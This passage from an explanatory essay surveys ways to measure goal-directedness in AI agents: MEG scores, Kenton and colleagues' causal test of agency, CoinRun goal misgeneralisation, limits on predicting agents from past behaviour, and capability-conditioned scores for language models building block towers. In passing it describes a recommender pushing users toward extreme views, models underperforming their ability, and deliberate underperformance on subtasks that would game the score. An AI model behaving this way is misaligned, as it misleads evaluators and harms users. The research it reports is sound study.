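
The search over goals largely removes the problem because it can find a utility function that makes all mistakes about equally costly. If the agent has four moves and spreads its 10% of mistakes evenly over the three inferior ones, an observer can beat chance by at most 0.95 nats per move, which is 69% of the maximum of 1.39. 69% of 37.8 is 26, almost exactly the score the search achieved. The higher score therefore reflects nearly everything predictable about the agent, but it comes from a utility function that the agent was not given.

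In the other experiment, the agent always acted optimally, and MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal to two, three or four cells along the top row and right-hand column.

| Cells in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

A smaller example shows why an easier goal lowers the score for the true reward. A robot makes three moves in an open grid, all straight up. There are 4³ = 64 sequences of three moves, and only one ends three cells up. If the goal is to reach that cell, the robot scores ln 64, or 4.16 nats. Three sequences reach each of the two cells diagonally below it. If the goal includes those cells too, seven of the 64 sequences succeed, and the score for the same behaviour falls to ln(64/7), or 2.21 nats. In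 a deterministic environment, an agent that always succeeds scores ln(1/p), where p is the fraction of move sequences that succeed. This is close to Yudkowsky's optimisation power, but in nats instead of bits.

An observer who doesn't assume the true goal can propose the narrow one and still get 4.16. The same thing happened in CliffWorld. Maps of where the agent spent its time show that it headed for the same part of the goal whether the goal had one cell or four, so a utility function that rewarded only the nearer cells predicted its behaviour much better than the true reward did. The best goal found may therefore be narrower than the goal the agent was trained to pursue, and an evaluator shouldn't assume it describes what the agent would do if, for example, someone blocked those nearer cells.

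The table has two irregularities. The score for the true reward rises slightly between three and four cells, even though the task gets easier. With one cell, the best goal found scores lower than the true reward, although the true reward depends only on position and so was among the goals the network was meant to cover. The search evidently missed about a tenth of the available score, even in a grid of only 40 cells.

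### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard test MEG on variants of the mouse example in which the goal is out of reach. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so all strategies are equally good for getting it, and wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing the goal. They conclude that any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

The formula gives the opposite result, because a mouse that can't affect whether it gets cheese scores zero whatever it does. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could achieve in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. The scores are equal, but they are also no higher than the score for random choice. The reply would work only against a version of MEG that divided each score by the highest achievable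 for that goal, which here would mean dividing zero by zero.

The example still shows that a score of zero may be misleading. A hungry mouse that methodically searches every corner of the empty grid also scores zero for getting cheese. An observer could detect its goal by putting cheese in the grid, or by choosing a target that the mouse can affect, such as how many cells it has searched. MacDermott and colleagues accept the general point, and say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness in one set of variables doesn't show that the system lacks it.

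Rajcic and Søgaard's second variant replaces the mouse with a stone that wants cheese but can't move. They concede that the result about causal influence may already cover this case, and it does. If the stone has only one option, chance already predicts its behaviour perfectly. If the observer's model gives it several options that have no effect, every policy has the same expected utility, so assuming that the stone wants cheese doesn't improve the prediction. The stone can get a positive score only if the observer's causal model includes moves it could have made, as with the lectern that wants to stay put.

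In another variant, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the answer here depends on what it means to affect a utility function, because the mouse's choices lead to different states that happen to have the same utility. MacDermott and colleagues state their result for cases where no arrows lead from the decision to the utility, and an observer might well draw such arrows here. The score is still zero, because their proof requires only that all policies have equal expected utility, which is true here however the observer draws the diagram.

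The choice of target matters, as Rajcic and Søgaard suspected. If the mouse always takes the longer way round, it scores zero for the goal of ending up in the black hole, but it may score highly for the goal of staying out of it as long as possible. These are different goals, and it seems right that a measure should separate them.

### Two mice

Their objection about several agents is harder to answer. Suppose two mice are in a grid with cheese at one end. Each can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and they move at the same time. If each decision depends on the other, the arrows in the diagram form a loop. A causal Bayesian network can't contain loops, so MEG isn't defined for this diagram.

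The loop comes partly from how the observer describes the situation. If the mice move at the same time, neither can react to the other's current move. If they react to each other's previous moves, the observer can draw a separate variable for each move, so the arrows only run forward in time.

Rajcic and Søgaard's deeper worry is that when the mice compete for the cheese, the best move for one depends on the other's policy. A mouse that sees its rival turn away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. The standard approach is to solve for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which neither mouse could do better by changing only its own. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

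But an observer who wants to score one mouse doesn't need an equilibrium. They can treat the rival as part of the environment, as long as they know how it behaves. Suppose the rival goes for the cheese 90% of the time and always gets there first, while a crumb worth 0.3 of the cheese lies on the other side. Going for the cheese is worth 0.1 to our mouse on average, and going for the crumb is worth 0.3. A mouse that always takes the crumb scores 0.69 for wanting food. An observer who left out both the rival and the crumb would also calculate 0.69, but with a negative β, and would conclude that the mouse was avoiding cheese.

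The score applies only to the rival's present policy, so if the rival is learning, the observer has to keep measuring. The observer must also assume that the mouse knows how its rival behaves. A mouse that wrongly expects a bluff may act sensibly on that belief and still get a low score. These are serious practical difficulties for AI systems that work among people and other AI systems, who adapt to them. They make the score less reliable, though it can still be computed.

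### Cost and later work

The CliffWorld experiments ran on a laptop. Soft value iteration calculates a value for every action in every state at every step, and must do so again whenever β changes. That is easy with 40 states, but adding 20 switches to the grid, each on or off, would multiply the number of states by about a million. MacDermott and colleagues warn that larger problems may be intractable. They suggest estimating the values from samples, which would make the lower bound on the score approximate.

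Recordings of a system's behaviour aren't enough either. The observer can average over recorded runs instead of over the system's policy, but to calculate what a softmax agent would do, they need to know, or be able to test, how the environment responds to actions that weren't recorded.

Short recordings also inflate the score. MacDermott and colleagues describe the average over recorded runs as an unbiased estimate, but this holds only for a fixed β, and in practice the observer fits β to the same runs. A mouse that moves at random might find the cheese seven times out of ten, and would then score 0.08 nats. Its average score over many sets of ten trials would be about 0.05 nats, although its true score is zero. The error shrinks with longer recordings but grows with the number of goals the observer tries.

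MacDermott and colleagues hoped to extend MEG to the inside of neural networks by scoring an agent against utility functions that take the network's hidden states as input. Arghal and colleagues, who cite MEG among the measures they build on, combined behavioural and internal evidence differently. In the behavioural tests, they compared a language model, gpt-oss-20b, with an optimal policy in fully visible grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. The model's moves became less accurate and more random as the grids grew and the walls became denser. A MEG score for reaching the exit would also fall, even if the harder grids had merely exceeded the model's ability.

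Their experiment also shows a practical problem with scoring language models. MEG needs the probability of each action, but the probabilities a language model assigns to its words don't reliably provide this. Once the model has finished reasoning, it gives one move a probability close to 1, even if it would have chosen differently on another attempt. Arghal and colleagues therefore ran the model ten times on each grid and counted how often it chose each move, which took more computation.

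Some of their grids contained an object that looked like a goal but had no use. When a grid had a key but no door to unlock, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards it. In other grids, two equally short paths led to the exit and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of these runs. The goal of reaching the exit gives no reason to prefer either path, so an observer could predict the model better by supposing that it also values keys. The gain would be small, only 0.06 nats out of a possible 0.69 if one treats the 67% as a single choice between two paths.

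## Adaptation when the consequences of actions change

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Their example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly and so stops the water very well. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size, whereas a plumber would fetch a bigger one. A record of behaviour in one setting often can't show whether a system would adapt in this way. For example, a mouse that turns right because it has learned that the cheese is there gets the same MEG score as one that turns right out of habit, as long as the cheese stays on the right.

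### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists already had a test of this kind for animals. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food less attractive, usually by letting the animal eat its fill. An animal that presses to get the food should press less, while one that presses out of habit should carry on as before. The experimenter gives no food during the test. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, which used the method on rats, explains that the animals then have to rely on what they know about the action and its outcome.

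Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Some of the mice had two days of practice on the final schedule and others had seven. Before each test, a mouse could drink freely for 45 minutes, on one day the flavour it had worked for and on another day the other flavour. Comparing the two days separates a loss of interest in one flavour from simply being full. The score was

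presses on the devalued day / (presses on the devalued day + presses on the other day)

A mouse that presses 20 times on the devalued day and 80 times on the other scores 0.2, and one that presses equally on both days scores 0.5. Mice with little practice pressed much less on the devalued day, while those with more practice pressed about equally on both.

In a second test, the drink now arrived every 20 seconds without any pressing, and each press restarted the wait, so mice could get the most drinks by not pressing at all. The mice with more practice pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks as a result.

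Both groups had learned at a similar rate at first, and both clearly preferred the lever that worked. An observer who saw only the training sessions would have had little reason to call one group more goal-directed than the other. When Manusky and colleagues inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, the mice with more practice became sensitive to both changes again.

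### Persistence and plasticity

*Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) measures how a system copes with a change in its own position. *Persistence* is the system's tendency to return to a path towards the goal after a disturbance. A homing torpedo is persistent if it turns back towards the ship after the noise of passing whales draws it off course. *Plasticity* is the ability to find a path to the goal from different starting distances.

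The formula for persistence is

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

where *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that go towards the goal, and *R* is the share that would go towards it by chance. If a robot in a corridor makes eight moves out of ten towards its charger, *R* is 0.5 and its persistence is 0.6. If it does the same along the edge of a grid, where only one of the three available moves brings it closer, *R* is 1/3 and its persistence is 0.7.

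Lee and McShea measure plasticity by plotting the length of the system's path against its starting distance from the goal and dividing 1 by the slope. A system that always goes straight to its goal scores 1. One whose path grows by two metres for every extra metre of starting distance scores 0.5.

Lee and McShea tried both measures on *E. coli* bacteria swimming towards a chemical that attracts them. Persistence was about 0.04 in most of the channel, so roughly 52% of the recorded movements went the right way. Plasticity was 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another. A person feeling for a hidden heat source under a metal plate had a higher persistence, between 0.08 and 0.47 at most distances, but a plasticity of only 0.18. Lee and McShea warn against ranking the two species on these figures, because the tasks were so different. The bacteria's plasticity may also be too high, because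 it covers only those that reached the line while the camera was recording, and long, winding paths from far away were the most likely to be cut off. They mention this selection but expect its effect to be small.

The observer needs to know where the goal is before calculating either number, and Lee and McShea say the numbers can't show whether a system has a goal. A ball in a bowl, for instance, returns to the bottom after a push and gets there from any side, whatever happens to it at the bottom. Similarly, if someone crossed a simple torpedo's rudder controls so that left became right, it would steer away from the ship and never correct itself.

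### The causal test

Kenton and colleagues turn adaptation into an experiment. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, and the mouse can't see it. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

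| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | Right |

The *object-level variables* describe what happens on one trial: the direction the mouse chooses, the square it ends up in and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which determines how that object-level variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism is the mouse's decision rule for its choice, *p* for its position and *q* for whether it gets the cheese.

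The observer changes *p* or *q* for many trials in a row, waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle, and checks whether its decision rule has changed. Moving the cheese on a single trial would not be a fair test, because the mouse could not know it had moved. If changing only one mechanism changes the decision rule, the observer draws an arrow from that mechanism to the rule.

Two further checks show what the mouse is adapting for. First, the observer gives the mouse cheese wherever it is. A mouse that wants to be on the right-hand square only to get cheese will then stop adjusting to the ice, while one that likes the square for its own sake will keep adjusting. Second, the observer makes the mouse's choice have no effect on where it ends up. If the mouse's rule still responds to changes in *p* or *q*, the reason must be something other than the effects of its choice.

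Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right decisions and goals if every agent makes the best choice after every change and does not switch between equally good rules for no reason. The proof also assumes that the observer can impose any relationship between the variables. Few real animals or AI systems meet these conditions exactly, though a mouse that adapts imperfectly would still show some response.

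The test proposed by Kenton and colleagues gives a yes-or-no result, so a mouse that adapts to one kind of change gets the same result as one that adapts to every kind. Kenton and colleagues point out that their test works even for a single choice between two options, which is too little behaviour to compress for Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices.

An observer who wants a graded measure could calculate MEG over several settings at once. Suppose half the trials have *q* = 0.9 and half have *q* = 0.1, *p* stays at 0.75, and the mouse has had time to learn which setting it is in. A mouse that always makes the better choice scores 0.69 nats, the maximum. A mouse that always goes right gets no more cheese than a random one, so it scores zero. In the original setting alone, both mice would have scored 0.69.

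The test can also miss agents. A shopkeeper may give honest change only because customers would otherwise stop coming. If customers decide whether to visit before they see their change, and the observer holds their habits fixed, honesty has no effect on the shopkeeper's income. The test then classes the shopkeeper's honesty as a fact of nature. Another problem is that the test treats a person and a robot that share a goal as one agent.

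Kenton and colleagues used the test to question a proposed safeguard for content recommenders. A recommender rewarded for clicks might push users towards extreme views, since people with extreme views are easier to predict. The safeguard would instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. On a simple diagram, the recommender then has no incentive to change users' opinions. But if developers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions and therefore the recommendations. The recommender then adapts to changes in how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a sign that the influence is goal-directed.

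### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose a thermostat switches a heater on whenever the room is below 20 degrees, and someone alters the heater so that it cools. At 18 degrees, the thermostat switches the heater on, the room gets colder, and the heater stays on. The thermostat responds to the temperature but not to the change in what its action does, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent.

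If the thermostat's designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built the thermostat to switch the heater on when the room was too warm. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore does adapt, and so counts as an agent.

A *frozen* policy, one that no longer learns, is usually in the same position. Suppose a robot in a corridor learns to move right to reach its charger, and someone swaps its motor wires after training. The robot will run into the left-hand wall and stay there. If its developers retrained it with the wires swapped, it would learn to give the opposite command and reach the charger again. Kenton and colleagues therefore classify the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. They think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

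Evolution in a different world would have given people different spinal reflexes, so by the same reasoning a reflex together with evolution is an agent, which is odd. Treating a system and the process that created it as one agent is useful for explaining why the system behaves as it does. It is much less useful for predicting what one copy of the system will do if its situation changes, because the process that created it won't be rerun before it acts.

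The answer also depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues consider a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its reading is correct. If the diagram includes all three, the blueprint counts as a decision and the correct reading as its goal. If the observer leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer counts as the decision, because someone would have built a different one if the temperature scale had changed. The designer's adaptation then appears to belong to the thermometer. If the observer leaves out whether the reading is correct, the thermometer counts as the goal.

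### Models that adapt within their context

A thermostat could pass the test by itself if it checked its own effects and, for example, reversed its rule whenever ten minutes of heating had made the room colder. Many language models can do something similar even though their weights stay fixed during use. Their output depends on the *context window*, the text a model can take into account at one time, which can include the results of its earlier actions.

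Suppose a model has to choose between two search tools twenty times in one session, and tool A works far more often than tool B. The observer then starts a new session with their success rates swapped. If the model ends up mostly using tool B, it has adapted without any retraining.

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case in which an algorithm repeatedly picks an option and receives a reward. Its second choice depends on the result of its first, so a lasting change in the rewards changes its later choices. If the observer leaves the first round out of the diagram and treats the later choices as the system's rule, that rule responds to the change, and the algorithm counts as an agent. In one sense the language model's policy never changes, since the same weights would produce the same probabilities from the same text, but the model acts differently once it has seen the new results. Similarly,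 people evolved the ability to adapt and can use it without evolving again.

A system can adapt to a change in which of two tools works better just by following the rule "keep using a tool while it works, and switch when it fails". If one tool works 90% of the time and the other 10%, a system following this rule will settle into using the better tool 90% of the time, whichever one it is. But the rule fails on every attempt after the first if tool A works only on odd-numbered attempts and tool B only on even-numbered ones. A system that also adapted to this pattern, and to a tool that charged for each search, would give much better evidence that it was trying to find things.

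An observer can also tell a language model that a tool has changed. If the model behaves as before, it may not have understood or believed the message, so its failure to adapt is weak evidence that it lacks the goal. Experiments that change the grids through which language models move need similar care.

### Goals that agree in training

A frozen policy can also respond to changes it can see, if its training prepared it for them. A robot that was trained with its charger in many places may well go to the charger when it is somewhere new. If the charger was always in the same place during training, the robot may have learned to go to that place rather than to the charger.

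In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the hazards but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment to explain how models can acquire unwanted goals.

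"Get the coin" and "go right" required the same behaviour in the training levels, so no score based on those levels could distinguish them. Even with the coin moved, the success rate alone was misleading because it suggested a fairly strong interest in coins. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

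Langosco and colleagues then tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it reached it. The agent's network also had a *critic*, which estimated future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin made no clear difference to them. An observer who inferred the goal from the critic would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

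They also scored goal misgeneralisation in a small gridworld, using Orseau and colleagues' comparison. The possible goals were all the accessible squares.

| Behaviour | Agent loss | Device loss | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30.0 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when the starting position changes | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
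| Reaches the goal from anywhere, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The policy that went to the old position scored as highly as the one that did what its designers wanted. A measure of goal-directedness should give this result, so an evaluator has to look at both the score and which goal fits best. The overtrained mice and the CoinRun agent both ignored a change in the reward, but the CoinRun agent could still find its way through new levels, so its behaviour still served a goal.

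A means to an end can also become a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of the keys. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, it behaved as if it valued keys for their own sake.

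More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to seek it in new places. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to predict such outcomes by training agents to seek one object, or first one and then another, and recording which object they choose when a new environment contains two.

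### What past behaviour can rule out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can predict about an AI's choices in a changed environment from its behaviour in the old one. They make two main assumptions. The first is that the AI is optimal, meaning that it always makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its *world model*, its picture of what causes what. The second is that this model is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the results of every possible decision in the old environment. The observer also sees those results and knows the AI's utility *Y*, which lies between 0 and 1.

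These assumptions make the observer's task easier by ruling out mistakes and hidden goals, but the observer still doesn't know what the AI believes about situations it hasn't met.

Suppose the environment changes so that some variables *Z* always have the value *z*, and the AI has to act in a situation *c*. For each decision *d*, the observer needs three numbers from the occasions in the old environment when the AI made that decision. Let *a* be the share of them in which the situation was *c* and *Z* had the value *z*, let *m* be the average utility in those cases, and let *u* be the share in which *Z* had some other value. The lowest and highest expected utilities that the observations allow are then

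lowest(*d*) = *a* × *m* / (*a* + *u*)

highest(*d*) = (*a* × *m* + *u*) / (*a* + *u*)

By the theorem, the observer can rule out a decision *d′* if and only if the worst case for some other decision *d* is better than the best case for *d′*, that is, if lowest(*d*) − highest(*d′*) is above zero.

The reasoning is easier to follow without a special situation *c*. When *Z* already had the value *z*, fixing it there changes nothing, so the observed results still apply. In all other cases, the observer doesn't know what the AI thinks would have happened. Counting all of those cases as complete failures gives the lowest value, and counting them all as complete successes gives the highest.

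Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. *Z* = 1 means improved blood pressure, and *Y* = 1 means a good outcome. The AI will then treat new patients, who all take a second drug that sets *Z* to 1. Two possible world models make the same predictions about the original patients but different predictions about the new ones. In each pair below, the first number is the outcome under treatment 0 and the second is the outcome under treatment 1.

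| Patient type | Original *Z* | Original outcomes | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Treatment 1 is better for the original patients, so the AI would have chosen it. With the drug, an AI with the first model will still choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second will switch to treatment 0.

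By the theorem, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Patients of types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of the total, already had *Z* = 1. Treatment 1 worked for both types and treatment 0 only for type 4. The lowest value for treatment 1 is therefore 0.4, and the highest for treatment 0 is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The difference is −0.4, so the AI might think treatment 1 worse by as much as 0.4. In the other direction, the lowest value for treatment 0 is 0.2 and the highest for treatment 1 is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, a difference of −0.8. With no data, both bounds would be −1, so the observations do narrow the possibilities.

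The answer would be clear with more favourable data. Suppose 90% of the original patients already had *Z* = 1, and treatment 1 worked for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 20%. The lowest possible value for treatment 1 is then 0.72 and the highest possible value for treatment 0 is 0.28, so the AI must choose treatment 1.

If the observer and the AI know only that something about *Z* will change, but not how, no amount of observation can rule out any decision. Relaxing the assumptions also loosens the bounds. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's beliefs about the original patients to be slightly wrong, the medical bounds went from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88.

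*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that results on such limits take the agent's utility function as given, but an agent may have learned a goal that matches the intended one only in training. Bellot and colleagues partly address this. If the AI's own measure of health is positive in at least 90% of the cases where the real measure is positive, the medical bounds become −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing connects the two measures, both bounds are −1.

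The theorem covers every world model that fits the data, including very contrived ones, so real systems may be easier to predict than it suggests. CoinRun gives some reason to think so, although the uncertainty there was about the agent's goal. If the coin was away from the end in only 2% of training levels, the theorem's bound could be no better than 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, which excludes almost nothing, but including those levels changed the agent's behaviour a lot.

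### Tests that intervene

The limit applies to predictions about environments that the observer hasn't tried, so the observer can avoid it by testing the AI in those environments. A hospital could give the medical AI simulated patients with *Z* fixed at 1, let it learn how the treatments work for them, and see which treatment it chooses. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an AI in several altered environments gives tighter bounds, as long as it is grounded in all of them. If one of these is the environment of interest, the bounds meet and the observer knows which decision the AI thinks is best. The causal test, like experiments that identify an agent's rewards, can therefore answer questions that passive observation can't.

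Each experiment directly shows only how the AI responds to the change being tested. The AI's choice when *Z* is 1 may be a poor guide to its choice when the patients are older. If an observer can fix each of ten yes-or-no variables at yes, fix it at no or leave it alone, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible environments. Testing a well-chosen sample may be enough if the system generalises smoothly, but that is a further assumption.

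Some changes are also too dangerous to try. A developer can't give a model real control of a power grid just to see what it does, and a simulated grid helps only if the model would behave the same way with a real one. Where experiments aren't possible, knowledge of causes can sometimes help. In the medical example, Bellot and colleagues obtain tighter bounds by assuming that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the outcome once one further measured variable is taken into account. They see their results as support for designing or inferring AI systems' world models, so that people don't have to rely on past behaviour alone.

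## Separating willingness from ability in language models

When a system fails to reach a goal, its MEG score can't show whether it lacked the ability or wasn't pursuing that goal. These cases are easier to tell apart in language models, because a researcher can test a model on each part of a task separately and use the results to work out how well it should do on the whole task.

### Performance as a share of ability

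Everitt and colleagues turn this idea into a score, *capability-conditioned goal-directedness*:

GD = (E[*R*_actual] − E[*R*_random]) / (E[*R*_full] − E[*R*_random])

*R* is the return, or total reward on the task. The formula compares the model's average return with the average for random choice and with the highest average that any policy with the model's abilities could achieve. A model that fully uses its abilities scores 1, one that matches random choice scores 0, and one that does worse than random choice scores below 0. A score above 1 means that the researchers underestimated the model's abilities.

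Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and the return is the tower's height. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Random choice | Actual tower | Tower with full use of ability | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 cm | 16 cm | 16 cm | 1 |
| Strong | 15 cm | 17 cm | 19 cm | 0.5 |

The strong model builds the taller tower, so MEG would rank it higher for this goal. But it achieves only half of the improvement over chance that its abilities allow, while the weak model achieves all that its own abilities allow.

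The score is unreliable for models that can barely do the task. If full use of a model's ability would give 15.2 cm and the model averages 15.1 cm, it scores 0.5, but an error of 0.1 cm in its average could move the score to 0 or 1.

### Building towers from noisy measurements

Everitt and colleagues tested models in a text-based world containing three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If two blocks are 8 and 8.5 cm tall, a model that measures each once will get their order wrong about a third of the time. Averaging nine readings of each reduces this to about 10%.

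In the Information Gathering task, the model had to find the two tallest blocks and stack them. In Cognitive Effort, it was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In Plan and Execute, it also had to build the towers, with a 20% chance that each action would be replaced by a random one and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The Combined task was the same, except that the model had to measure the blocks first.

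To estimate ability, the researchers tested each part of the task separately. For example, they asked a model to report the height of a single block and recorded its error. They then simulated a model that measured just as accurately during the full task. Suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 7.5 cm tall, and the errors drawn from the record are +0.2, −0.5 and +0.4. The blocks then appear to be 9.2, 7.5 and 7.9 cm tall, so the simulated model stacks the first and third and gets 16.5 cm instead of the possible 17 cm. The average over 10,000 such simulations is the return the model should achieve if it fully uses its ability to measure.

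The researchers queried eight models in March and April 2025: three Gemini models from Google DeepMind, three GPT models from OpenAI and two Claude models from Anthropic. They used 30 random seeds. The newest models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now several generations old. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

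### Too few measurements

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and seemed to fall slightly short only on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

Taking fewer measurements can be sensible. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, then took three more readings of each of the two that looked tallest, and built the best tower. It had no reason to measure the short blocks again. But in a run of the Combined task, the same model measured five blocks once each, said it should probably take several readings, and built a poor tower without taking them. The score is based on tower height, not the number of readings, so taking fewer readings lowers the score only when it leads to a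 shorter tower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when Everitt and colleagues counted readings of a single block or tested whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower. They conclude that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model. However, all these tests used the same block world, and several shared subtasks, so the order could also have been stable because some models have a general difficulty with this kind of interaction.

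In one experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash did the Information Gathering task with either encouragement ("really go for it") or discouragement ("your answer doesn't matter, so why bother") added to the prompt. Encouragement improved performance and discouragement worsened it, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did much worse than its measured ability allowed. The encouragement included no information about how to measure blocks, so the improvement suggests that some of the shortfall was not due to a lack of ability.

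### Can the missing part be an ability?

The formula counts any failure to combine abilities as a failure to use them, even though combining them may itself be a skill. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language model agents, concludes that agents which get most individual steps right often fail the whole task. This may be because they are poor at noticing and undoing an early mistake.

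In Everitt and colleagues' logs, the models nearly always understood that they should measure the blocks and then compare arrangements, although the researchers had to add a nudge before all the models reliably realised that their first arrangement might not be the best. The researchers also tested whether long conversations caused the shortfall in performance by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they did the whole task by themselves, so the length of the conversation could not fully explain the shortfall.

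This check still leaves some doubt, because leading a model through the steps also spares it from deciding when it has measured enough. A model that was bad at that decision would improve just as much as one that was unwilling to make the effort.

Newer models show similar behaviour. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failed runs on each of two benchmarks by an agent using GPT-5-mini. The agent acted before getting the information it needed in 8 of the failures on household tasks and 11 of those on tasks involving everyday apps. *ACCORD* proposes that agents treat gathering information as optional when they are confident, even wrongly so. In *OptionWorld* (2026), which tests models as long-term personal assistants, the most common problem was missing or unassembled information, at 30.2%, followed by not taking or adjusting an available action, at 21.3%.

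Neither benchmark compares these failures with the same model's ability on isolated subtasks, so neither can establish that the model was unwilling rather than unable. An agent that wrongly believes one reading is enough is overconfident, which is different from not caring about the result. The run in which Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised that it needed more readings but carried on without taking them is better evidence of unwillingness, but it is only one run.

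### Do subtasks reveal full ability?

A model may also hold back on the subtasks. In one log, Gemini 1.5 Flash measured a block 9.46 cm tall three times and reported 9.26 cm, although there was no limit on the number of readings. The average of three readings has a standard error of about 0.55 cm, and thirty readings would have lowered it to 0.17 cm. The estimate of the model's ability therefore also reflects how much effort it made.

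A model that makes the same small effort on the subtasks and the whole task scores 1, and deliberately doing badly on the subtasks would also raise its score. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones, and point out that their models did better on the small ones. This is evidence that the models made more effort on small tasks, but not that they made their full effort. A score well below 1 is therefore more informative than a score of 1, provided the model knew how to combine the subtasks.

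The score also measures only how directed the model is toward the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the model to give short answers and finish promptly, which would give it a reason to stop measuring early. It would then be pursuing several goals at once, like a person who stops working to save energy. Its score would correctly show that it isn't doing all it can for the tower, but not that it is weakly goal-directed overall.

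### Automating one half of a task

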